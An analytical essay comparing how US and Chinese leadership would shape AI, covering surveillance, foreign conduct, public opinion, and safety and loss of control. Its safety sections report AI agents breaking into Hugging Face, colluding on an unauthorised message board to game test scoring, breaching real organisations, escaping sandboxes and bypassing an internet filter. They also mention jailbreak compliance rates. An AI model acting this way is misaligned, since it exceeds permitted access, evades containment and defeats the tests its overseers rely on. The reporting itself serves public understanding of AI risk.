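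They then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy more facial recognition where they expect trouble, so simply comparing protests in places with more and less of it would mislead. The researchers instead looked at weather that usually brings people out to protest, and found that it led to less unrest where police had already built up more facial recognition. AI bought by other government offices made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from police use of the technology and not from local wealth or modernity.

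Police forces that bought more facial recognition also later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. The state kept control with fewer people, and so with fewer who might refuse orders, which is Forethought's mechanism on a small scale.

The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of receiving a first contract that followed unrest, a company was producing about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, many of them for ordinary commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, contrary to the common view that dictatorship stifles new technology.

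The study measures unrest with a database of news reports, which may miss protests that censors hid. It covers facial recognition only up to 2020, so it provides little evidence about what language models might add. It also rejects the claim that China's stability comes mainly from AI. The study shows that AI can make a strong regime somewhat stronger, which is far from showing that the regime can never fall.

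### The problem of false alarms

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt that prediction can ever give a ruler secure control. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the threshold is low, the ruler catches more opponents but also punishes many loyal citizens, which creates new opponents, and raising it to spare the innocent means missing real threats.

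Better software may not solve this. In a hypothetical city of a million people, 100 are planning to organise protests. If a system found 90 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 10,000 innocent people, and fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be correct. If the police then raised the threshold for an alarm, so that false alarms fell to about 1,000 and the system found only 50 organisers, about one alarm in twenty would be correct, but half of the organisers would go unnoticed.

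People make the problem worse by adapting. Citizens wear masks, use coded language and move to private chats. Local officials, whose careers depend on keeping order, manipulate the figures they report. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a cycle in which the state tightens control at sensitive moments, then abruptly loosens it after a backlash. Their main example is the end of zero-Covid, when protesters held up blank sheets of paper, leaving censors no words to block. But that crisis began with lockdowns rather than a mistaken prediction about dissent, so it is better evidence that the party can misjudge the public than that its algorithms fail.

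Newer evidence points to technical weakness. A law on "ethnic unity" that took effect in mid-2026 requires much more policing of minority languages. In *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez found that the models he tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian on request, and he concludes that AI cannot yet fully meet the law's demands. That may change, since he also found that the state has made progress in collecting data on minority languages.

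False alarms restrain a ruler only if they can hurt him. They could provoke wide anger in Chinese cities with a Han majority, but in Xinjiang the state detained perhaps a million people and faced few consequences for its mistakes, because its victims had no way to punish it. Prediction also matters less for keeping order among a ruler's allies, who in Svolik's study removed far more dictators than popular uprisings did. A few hundred generals and ministers are easier to watch closely than a billion citizens, and a ruler like Xi can dismiss one on suspicion alone.

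The problem of false alarms also doesn't affect the most serious dangers Forethought describes. Automated soldiers that never refuse orders are useful to a dictator even if he cannot predict who will protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian give good reasons to doubt that surveillance alone could make the party's rule permanent, but those reasons don't apply to automated force.

### Does AI bring the two countries closer together?

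The two countries differ most in how hard it would be for a leader to put loyal AI in charge of the army and the bureaucracy. An American president would need Congress to pay for the AI, companies to build it and officers to accept it, while reporters could expose the plan and courts could delay it. Trump has weakened several of these checks, but from January the opposition will control both chambers of Congress. Xi commands the army through the Central Military Commission, which now has only one other member, and no Chinese company, court or newspaper could openly refuse him.

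Xi also has a stronger reason to want soldiers who cannot conspire, because he has just expelled his most senior general. Distrust might also slow him down, since he would have to rely on the engineers who built the machines and on the machines' security against hackers. But if both countries got loyal military AI at the same time, China would probably face less resistance to adopting it.

Once a leader had an obedient automated army, the difference between the two countries would largely disappear. An American ruler could ignore elections, and the country's long democratic history would no longer help to remove him. Americans would also have lost more, because they can now expect to vote out a bad government within a few years, while Chinese citizens must wait for the party to correct itself.

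AI therefore widens the difference between American and Chinese leadership in the short run and could erase it later. American checks on presidential power matter more than usual now because they can still stop a president from installing AI systems that would make him impossible to remove. That advantage would shrink quickly if Congress let one person command the military's AI, if a single company supplied most of it, or if the rules about whose orders it follows became secret.

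## Does the difference matter to people outside both countries?

Nearly four in five people live in neither the United States nor China. Congress, the courts and American voters could still stop a president from putting AI loyal to him in charge of the country, but they have much less reason to protect people in Kenya or Denmark. American freedom matters to people outside both countries only to the extent that it changes how the United States treats foreigners.

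### Is authoritarianism an internal matter?

Some critics of the AI race think outsiders should judge the two powers by their foreign conduct rather than their political systems, because a country can be authoritarian without being aggressive abroad, or aggressive without being authoritarian. Oman is an absolute monarchy that rarely threatens other countries. The United States had a much higher democracy score than it does now when it invaded Iraq in 2003, and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence that followed. Even Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants to keep advanced chips out of China, has written that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Chinese Communist Party's AI-enabled repression.

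In the LessWrong post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a citizen of neither country saw no obvious reason to support either side. Several replies cited Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. These are internal matters by the critics' definition, but they become relevant if an AI lead is as decisive as Aschenbrenner expects. Foreigners would then live under the leading country's power without a vote, and the best guide to their future would be how each government treats people already in that position.

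China does far worse on this test. It detained perhaps a million people in Xinjiang, and in Hong Kong it crushed freedoms it had promised by treaty to preserve until 2047. The nearest American equivalent is the treatment of foreigners in immigration custody. The government has deported some of them in defiance of court orders, but they had help from lawyers, judges and reporters, and one of them, Kilmar Abrego Garcia, was brought back to the United States. If AI gives its leader only a moderate advantage, the critics are right that conduct abroad is the better test.

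### American wars, sanctions and threats

The United States has used far more force abroad in 2026 than China. In January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and on 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. By autumn many Americans still expected the conflict to last for months, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans feel about G20 countries*. China's last full-scale war was its invasion of Vietnam in 1979. It has fought deadly clashes since, including one in 2020 that killed 20 Indian soldiers, but none as large as the US wars in Iraq or Iran.

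American sanctions can disrupt the lives of people abroad because so many banks and technology companies are American or need access to dollars. By the end of 2025 the Trump administration had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over its cases against Israeli leaders and its earlier investigation of American troops. One of the judges, Nicolas Guillou of France, told *Le Monde* that companies including Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts. The American government could also cut him off from American AI models, and such a loss will matter more as people come to depend on the models for work.

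The administration has tried to influence foreign courts in other ways. In July 2025 it sanctioned the Brazilian judge leading the case against Jair Bolsonaro and announced a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro anyway, and the administration lifted the sanctions on the judge that December.

Trump has put pressure on allies too. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory, and withdrew the threat within days. Allies can still refuse him. IntelliNews' *Trump’s global disapproval reaches all-time high* reports that Spain would not let American forces use its airbases to move supplies to the Middle East during the Iran war.

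The greatest harm to outsiders may come from American cuts to foreign aid. A modelling study in *The Lancet* in 2025 projected that deep cuts could lead to about 14 million additional deaths by 2030. That figure is uncertain because other donors might fill some of the gap or Congress might restore some of the money. But it also implies that American aid had been saving millions of lives, which counts strongly in favour of the system that provided it. China has never run a health programme abroad of comparable size.

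### Chinese pressure on neighbours and critics

Beijing claims Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people that it has never governed, and a 2005 law authorises "non-peaceful means" to take it. Chinese military aircraft fly near the island almost daily, and in December 2025 the army held live-fire exercises around it. An invasion would probably end Taiwanese democracy. It would also endanger the factories that make most of the world's best chips, so even distant countries would suffer.

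China claims waters in the South China Sea that belong to its neighbours under international law. An arbitration tribunal rejected China's broadest claims in 2016, but China ignored the ruling. Its coast guard has since rammed Philippine boats and fired water cannon at them, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb in one confrontation in 2024. China also punishes governments through trade. It imposed tariffs on Australian wine and barley in 2020 after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19.

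Chinese people who live abroad are the clearest example of how internal repression can extend into foreign conduct. Freedom House recorded 1,219 physical attacks, abductions, deportations and similar acts by governments against exiles between 2014 and 2024, and attributes 272 of them to China, more than to any other government. Hong Kong police have offered rewards of up to HK$1 million for the arrest of activists in Britain, North America and Australia. A Uyghur in Turkey or Germany may also stop speaking out because the police can visit relatives in Xinjiang.

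Chinese companies sell some of the same surveillance tools to other governments. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, above all in years of domestic unrest. It found no such pattern in purchases of American AI. The buyers wanted the technology, and American companies sell surveillance tools widely too. But a Chinese lead would probably make the tools better and cheaper for the governments that most want to control their people.

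In recent years, the United States has killed more foreigners and broken more agreements with its friends, while China has done more to pursue critics in exile and to threaten a neighbour's existence as a democracy. People in Tehran and Taipei would reasonably disagree about which is worse. This record also reflects what each country was able to do. The United States has had the world's strongest military for decades and has used it often. China has been weaker, and fear of the American military may explain part of its restraint over Taiwan. It would have less reason for that fear if it led in military AI.

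### How democratic decline changes American foreign policy

Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Effects of U.S. Democratic Backsliding on U.S. Power* (2026) that democratic decline at home weakens the United States in four ways.

- **Attractiveness.** Shared democratic values once held America's alliances together, and those bonds are loosening. Pete Hegseth told an audience in Asia in May that "the bedrock of a durable partnership is not based on idealistic values".
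- **Reliability.** Deep polarisation makes foreign policy lurch when the presidency changes hands. Obama signed a nuclear agreement with Iran, Trump abandoned it, Biden tried to revive talks, and Trump then went to war.
- **Effectiveness.** The White House cut the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy, by about 80%. More than a hundred ambassadors' posts were vacant over a year into Trump's term, and career officials have learned to fear giving candid advice.
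- **Focus.** The president's family has property and cryptocurrency deals in the Gulf, which let foreign governments seek favours by enriching it.

Carothers expects the damage to outlast Trump, because polarisation has much older roots and expertise takes years to rebuild.

His second paper, *America Walks Away from Global Democracy* (2026), lists eight kinds of support for democracy abroad that the administration has reduced or reversed, including pressure on leaders who weaken their own democracies and help for countries that have just voted such leaders out. Democracy aid has fallen by close to 90%. The administration also backs candidates in foreign elections. In 2025 Trump endorsed a far-right candidate for president of Honduras and offered Argentina $20 billion on condition that the right-wing party won its legislative elections.

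These policies remove one of the clearest reasons for an outsider to prefer American leadership. The United States often supported dictators during and after the Cold War, but for fifty years it also paid for election monitors, independent newspapers and human rights groups, which China never did. A recovering democracy such as Poland or Hungary can now expect less help from Washington than it would have received in 2022.

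Carothers cannot easily separate the effects of backsliding from the effects of Trump's opinions. Voters could elect a president who obeyed every court and consulted Congress but still disliked alliances and foreign aid. American policy on Iran also reversed course before the sharpest fall in American democracy. Carothers's case is better supported on the quality of decisions. The administration closed its main aid agency without consulting Congress, and he thinks it went to war with Iran without thoroughly analyzing how Iran might respond, such as by closing the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil.

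A weaker United States might be good news for a country it threatens. But concentrating AI computing power requires help from allies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese and South Korean companies operate most of the leading factories. If their governments stop trusting Washington, they have less reason to enforce its export controls.

### Do open institutions make restraint credible?

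The political scientist G. John Ikenberry offered a well-known reason why foreigners might trust a powerful democracy. In *After Victory* (2001), he asked why weaker countries accepted American leadership after 1945 instead of uniting against it. They feared that a dominant country would bully or abandon them, and its promises alone could not reassure them. Ikenberry argued that the United States made its promises credible by binding itself through institutions such as NATO, and that its open political system helped. Allied governments could follow its debates, lobby Congress, find sympathetic officials and see policy changes coming, none of which they could do in Moscow.

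Critics such as Randall Schweller replied that the Soviet threat explained much of this restraint. Events after the Soviet collapse partly supported both sides. NATO survived and no coalition formed against the United States, as Ikenberry's theory would predict. But when France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq, American openness let them make their case but not block the invasion. Countries outside the alliances had even less protection. The United States helped to overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, while it was building the order Ikenberry admired.

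If his theory is right, a less open United States should lose foreign trust even if its military stays as strong. The evidence fits this prediction. Wike, Silver and colleagues (2026) found in *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* that 35% of Canadians considered the United States a reliable partner, down from 83% in 2022. The share of Germans who thought it took the interests of countries like theirs into account fell from 60% to 23% in three years. Both falls would also fit the simpler explanation that Canadians and Germans dislike tariffs and threats.

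Some of the old openness survives. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling in February helped foreign exporters, although American importers brought the case. A defence law Congress passed in December 2025 makes it harder for the president to withdraw large numbers of troops from Europe. In AI policy, however, allies have had very little of the access Ikenberry described. The June order on Anthropic's models and the November rule on data centres both came without warning. Export controls would be the main tool for managing an AI lead, and they belong to one of the least open parts of American government.

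China does much worse by the same test. Outsiders cannot watch the party leadership debate or lobby its members, so they have to rely on its word. Xi said at the White House in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but China later put missiles there. Smaller countries still trade and negotiate with Beijing, but few could tell in advance that it was about to change its policy. The theory still favours the United States, by a margin that depends on how much of American AI policy Congress and the courts can see and change.

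### Do personalist leaders start more conflicts?

In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) and an earlier article, Jessica Weeks sorted dictatorships by whether other members of the elite could punish the leader and whether the leadership was civilian or military. She then compared how often different governments started militarised disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force against another state, between 1946 and 1999. Civilian regimes in which the elite could punish the leader were no more likely to start disputes than democracies, but personalist regimes and military juntas were.

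Weeks suggests several reasons for this. A leader nobody can remove has less to fear from losing a war. Personalist rulers also tend to be ambitious and used to violence, and they surround themselves with people who are afraid to bring them bad news. She found that such rulers often lost the wars they started and stayed in power anyway.

These results undermine the common claim that China is dangerous abroad simply because one party rules it. China under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao had collective leadership and fixed retirements, and resembled the regimes that Weeks found to be about as cautious as democracies, but under Xi it no longer does. The purge of the army may also have removed the generals best placed to tell him that an invasion of Taiwan would fail. In the short run, the purge has probably made the army less ready to invade, so the danger may grow only as new commanders settle in.

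The United States is not a dictatorship, and its voters can still punish a leader for a bad war, as the November midterms showed. But Weeks's reasons apply to any leader to some degree. Carothers lists officials' fear of giving candid advice among the conditions under which Trump decided to attack Iran. The midterms came too late to prevent the war, but the new Congress could refuse to fund further fighting, the sort of constraint that Weeks's cautious regimes had.

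Her findings are a better guide to how each country might change than to which is more dangerous now. Her data include few great powers and count both threats and invasions as disputes. Powerful countries with distant bases also have more opportunities to fight. Xi has started no war since he removed the limit on his presidency in 2018, while Trump has started one in Iran. Both leaders have become harder to restrain, Xi much more so. If this trend continued in the United States, outsiders would lose part of the protection that elections and Congress provide, and an AI lead would make each bad decision more dangerous.

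### What people in other countries think

In 2025, Gallup asked people in more than 130 countries whether they approved of the leadership of the United States and China. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter) reports China's widest lead in nearly twenty years, measured before the war with Iran began. The lead came mostly from a fall in median approval of American leadership, from 39% in 2024 to 31%. Approval of American leadership fell by 39 points in Germany and now stands at 21% in NATO countries, according to Gallup's *US Leadership Approval*.

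*People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) compares views of the two countries, using Pew Research Center interviews with 42,151 adults in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. Pew has also asked whether people trust each country to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports answers from 25 countries, and *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) draws on 13,696 interviews in a different set of 12. All the figures in the table are medians.

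| Source | Question | Where and when | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | Approve of its leadership | More than 130 countries, 2025 | 31% | 36% |
| Schulman and colleagues | It respects its own people's freedoms | 36 countries, February to May 2026 | 39% | 26% |
| Schulman and colleagues | It is a reliable partner | 17 middle-income countries, February to May 2026 | 49% | 69% |
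| Schulman and colleagues | It interferes in other countries | 17 middle-income countries, February to May 2026 | 75% | 45% |
| Pew Research Center | Trust it to regulate AI | 25 countries, spring 2025 | 37% | 27% |
| Pew Research Center | Trust it to regulate AI | 12 mostly middle-income countries, February to May 2026 | 35% | 43% |

Many respondents seem to separate domestic freedom from foreign conduct, as the critics recommend. They think Americans are freer than Chinese people but that the United States interferes more in other countries. The two AI surveys do not show a shift towards China, because they cover different countries. The 2025 survey included many rich democracies, where people tend to dislike China, while the 2026 survey covered mostly middle-income countries, where people often like it.

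China is more popular than the United States in 25 of 36 places, according to Michigan Public's *China and Xi favored over U.S. and Trump in many nations* (2026). The United States is more popular in Israel, Japan, India, South Korea, the Philippines and Poland. Four of these six are Asian countries with reasons to fear China's military, which suggests that people near China judge it by its conduct. Malaysia complicates this explanation, because it also has a dispute with China in the South China Sea, yet 75% of Malaysians view China favourably and 19% view the United States favourably.

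Nigerians and Kenyans like both countries, and Latin Americans are divided. Europeans have turned sharply against the United States but don't feel much warmth towards China. In the Netherlands, whose government licenses ASML's exports, 25% of people view the United States favourably and 34% view China favourably.

Of the 12 countries surveyed in 2026, the Philippines was the only one where people trusted the United States to regulate AI more than they trusted either China or the European Union. People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and the Palestinian territories trusted China most. In the 2025 survey, 7% of Japanese adults trusted China to regulate AI, and about seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted the European Union.

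These answers are weak evidence of the quality of either country's AI rules, which few respondents could have studied. People who like a country tend to trust it on AI as well. In Peru, 57% of those with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. Approval of the United States also changes with its president. It was 49% in Gallup's surveys in Barack Obama's first year and 30% under Trump, so a new president could quickly regain much of it. China's ratings have moved much less, with Xi in power since 2012.

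Popularity abroad is weak evidence about which country would use an AI lead more safely. It matters more for whether other governments will cooperate with the leading country, since many of them answer to voters who dislike that country. In 45% of the countries Gallup surveyed, American and Chinese leadership both had more disapproval than approval, which gives some support to spreading compute beyond the two countries. In half of the 12 countries where Pew asked about AI in 2026, people trusted their own government to regulate it more than they trusted the US, China or the EU.

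## Would a Chinese lead be worse for AI safety and for the long-term future?

Polls and democracy scores don't measure whether anyone, American or Chinese, could control the most advanced AI. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Many researchers fear that a system much more capable than people could take power for itself. If that happened, it would hardly matter which country had built it. Which country leads matters before that point, because it affects how likely the leader is to notice the danger and stop.

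### Why the party might stop a dangerous system sooner

Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies the Chinese leadership, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that Beijing thinks about AI very differently from Silicon Valley. He cited a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier whom Xi trusts. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were.

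Shih's explanation is that the party fears somebody abroad, or even inside its own ranks, will use AI to take power from it, so it wants to be able to stop everything. He expects the party to place people with the authority to halt AI in every government agency and company that uses the technology. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has such a team, because every major Chinese internet company does.

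Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction think that the more obsessed with power the Chinese Communist Party is, the more it can be trusted to stop a rogue system. Anthropic describes advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center", and a regime that cannot tolerate one outspoken billionaire might well see that as a threat to its power.

They also see signs that Beijing will accept slower AI progress for the sake of other goals. It discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington eased its export controls. It has also publicised rulings that employers may not dismiss workers simply because AI can do their jobs, and companies that must keep paying those workers have less reason to buy the software.

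These examples show that Beijing can slow the use of AI when it wants to, but not that it would halt a model because the model was dangerous. Turning away American chips helps Huawei sell its own, and the rulings protect jobs and public order. Beijing's AI+ Initiative is meant to speed up the use of AI, and Shih agrees that officials greeted DeepSeek's success with enthusiasm.

Shih's example of a reason to shut a system down was a flood of material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, that spread faster than censors could handle. A system that was copying itself to other servers or cheating on its safety tests might write nothing a censor would object to, so people watching for banned content could miss the danger even though their off switch would still work.

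### What the laboratories test and publish

Chinese laboratories publish much less about safety than American ones. By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. None had published tests of whether its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, also tested the safeguards in DeepSeek's R1-0528 model. When testers used a common technique for bypassing them, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

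Both Anthropic and CAISI, which is part of a rival government, have a stake in the result. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone who doubts the test can repeat it. Safety practices may also have improved since 2025. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that ByteDance has expanded its safety testing. A laboratory can also test its models without publishing the results.

The CAISI test measures whether a model will help a malicious person misuse it. It provides little evidence about whether the model could escape its makers' control, since a model that refused every harmful request might still do so. Publishing weights bears more directly on loss of control, because once people around the world have downloaded a model, nobody, including the company that made it, can switch off every copy. Chinese companies have relied on open weights more than the leading American laboratories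 have, though Anthropic thinks they are starting to keep their best models private.

There is little evidence so far for another worry, that training models to censor teaches them to deceive. A model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen is no more a lie than its refusal to explain how to make methamphetamine.

### Whether warnings would reach the leadership

An off switch is useful only if someone tells the person who controls it that something is wrong. In Wuhan, police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang on 3 January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new virus. The government did not admit until 20 January that the virus spread between people, but three days later it sealed off the city of eleven million, acting faster than almost any democracy could have.

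An AI accident in China might follow the same pattern as the Wuhan outbreak. An engineer who saw a model behaving dangerously would have to report it privately to the company or the party, because going public could end in prison. The engineer's managers might prefer a superficial fix to telling Beijing that a prized national project was unsafe. The leadership might still learn of the danger in time if it grew over months, but a similar delay could be fatal if the system could copy itself across the internet in hours.

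American engineers can also come under pressure to keep quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. The company dropped the agreements after journalists exposed them. American engineers can still resign and speak to a newspaper or to Congress, and their employer cannot have them arrested for embarrassing it.

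### The accidents of summer 2026

Accidents in 2026 allow a partial comparison. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

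Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar accident while testing models with some of their safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. The technical findings, quoted in Willison (2026), list 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking exercises. The attacks failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

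The known Chinese case is milder. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment developed by AISI, while the American company Frontier Security was testing the model's defensive skills. It got out through a configuration mistake, without needing to find a new software flaw, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records no direct harm. The public learned of the escape from Frontier Security, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* (2026).

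No Chinese laboratory seems to have announced an accident like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese companies may have had fewer accidents because they have fewer chips on which to run agents, but they could also have kept some quiet. Counting known accidents would therefore make the more secretive country look safer.

The American record is alarming even so. OpenAI lost track of hundreds of agents and identified them as the attackers only after their victim had gone public. Anthropic's earliest breach stayed out of the news for about three months. But outsiders could then examine what had happened, publish the details and criticise the companies by name. Chinese companies face some of that scrutiny, because foreigners can test their models once they are available. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking skills around the time of its release in July, but they cannot see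 what happens inside Moonshot, its developer.

Hugging Face also found GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, useful in its own investigation. It chose the model because restrictions on American models had made them less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Open weights therefore help defenders, though they also make a dangerous model impossible to recall.

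### Pauses and a voluntary accord in the United States

American companies responded to the accidents before their government did. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the end of the month. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, and it later shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

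The companies lost time and money in these pauses, which is more than any Chinese laboratory has visibly given up for safety. But each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. In February, Anthropic had abandoned its promise to halt development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's change of policy shows a weakness in a common argument for American leadership. Advocates say that a large lead over China would give American laboratories time to be careful, whereas a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both sides racing recklessly. But an American laboratory's closest competitors are other American laboratories, so a year's lead over China gives none of them time to slow down unless they all do, which only the government can make happen.

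So far it has not tried. In September Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. On the 29th he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. In the accord, which no court can enforce, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety.

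States have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million (Mills 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). That is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the administration is challenging state AI laws. Still, California was able to pass the law even though Washington would not act.

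### Beijing's rules on loss of control

Chinese regulators have written about loss of control since September 2024. In a safety framework that year, they wrote that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". According to The Straits Times, guidelines from May 2026 tell developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and to leave final decisions to users. Mills reports that a third version of the framework, published in September, covers agents and open-source models.

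No American president has put the danger so plainly in official policy. But the first two frameworks were guidance rather than law, and the punishments Mills describes were for apps that broke rules on labelling AI content. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Beijing treats model safety mainly as a matter of protecting the regime. They want Washington to compete with China in setting AI standards, but their point is supported by a benchmark from a Chinese government think tank, which includes sensitive politics in its "content safety" category. Chinese regulators have much more detailed rules and much more practice for controlling what models say than for controlling what models do.

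China's newest proposal addresses the problem more directly. On 16 October two ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to Colville, the draft would ban the export of AI that is highly capable of writing and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes or copying itself. Companies would need a licence to export models above certain thresholds. One is 10^26 training operations, the figure the Biden administration used for its own controls. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)).

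An export ban does not stop anyone from building a dangerous model in China. It could slow the spread of the most dangerous open weights, but the draft exempts technology already in the public domain and offers automatic licences for some open-source exports. China has also used its export catalogue to gain leverage over other countries, most recently with rare earths. The immediate change is that companies must register covered exports before making them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that no earlier revision of the catalogue required this, and that registration will give Beijing better data for deciding what to license. The United States has no equivalent for American models.

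### Talks between the two governments

In September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

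When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). They announced no major breakthrough. Trump told the regional summit there that he opposed any global regulation that might restrain AI, while Xi called for the US and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

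Xi's position is the more cautious, but it also suits him, because China trails in AI and shared limits would constrain it less than they would constrain the United States. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), he promoted a new China-led body for AI cooperation at a conference in Shanghai in July and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". China might find restraint less attractive if it took the lead, and nobody can test this while it is behind. That is the main reason to be careful about using its present caution to predict how it would lead.

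On the evidence so far, a Chinese lead would probably increase the risk of accidents somewhat. The Chinese Communist Party could stop a known danger faster than Washington could, and its leaders take loss of control at least as seriously. But the party would have to learn of the danger first, and American accidents have come to light in ways that Chinese ones may not. Most of the published research on loss of control also comes from the United States and Britain. The American advantage comes mainly from companies, researchers and state governments, and little from the present administration.

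### Moral progress under one dominant country

Longtermists, who give great weight to people in the far future, disagree about how bad Chinese dominance would be if humans kept control of AI and AI gave China enough power to shape that future.

Some utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total welfare, think life under the Chinese Communist Party would be tolerable. They reason that the party represses people because it fears losing power, so a party protected by superintelligent systems might allow freer speech. Such systems might also run a planned economy without disasters like the Great Leap Forward. The persecution of the Uyghurs would remain a terrible wrong, but it would affect a tiny share of the trillions of beings who might one day live.

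Anyone who values rights or cultural diversity for their own sake will reject that last step, because it treats the forced assimilation of a people as almost harmless once complete. The claim that rulers become less repressive once they are secure also has little historical support. Stalin began the Great Terror after defeating his main rivals, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea for nearly eighty years without easing its repression. A defender could answer that neither Stalin nor the Kims were ever really secure, since their own guards could have killed them. That is true, but then the prediction is about a kind of ruler who has never existed.

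Even the utilitarians who expect tolerable welfare under Chinese leadership prefer an American lead, because they think the Chinese Communist Party would miss most of what the future could offer. Over a few centuries people abolished slavery, gave women the vote and began to worry about animal suffering. Societies that allowed open argument made many of these changes early. Nobody knows which of today's accepted practices will one day look as bad as slavery, and a world with one official doctrine would have few ways to find out. If the future is very large, the difference between a fairly good one and an excellent one could outweigh everything else in the comparison. On this view the problem is party rule, not Chinese culture. Taiwan shares much of that culture and in 2019 became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage.

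### Objections to the argument from moral progress

This argument makes the history look more one-sided than it is. Chinese philosophers called the Mohists argued for impartial concern for everyone in the fifth century BC, more than two thousand years before the English utilitarians. The communist government banned forced marriage and concubinage in 1950, when many American states still enforced racial segregation. China has no general law against cruelty to animals, but it has supported research on cultivated meat, whose sale Florida and several other states have banned. Many Americans also believe that some people deserve eternal punishment, and it would be dangerous to give people unlimited power to act on that belief.

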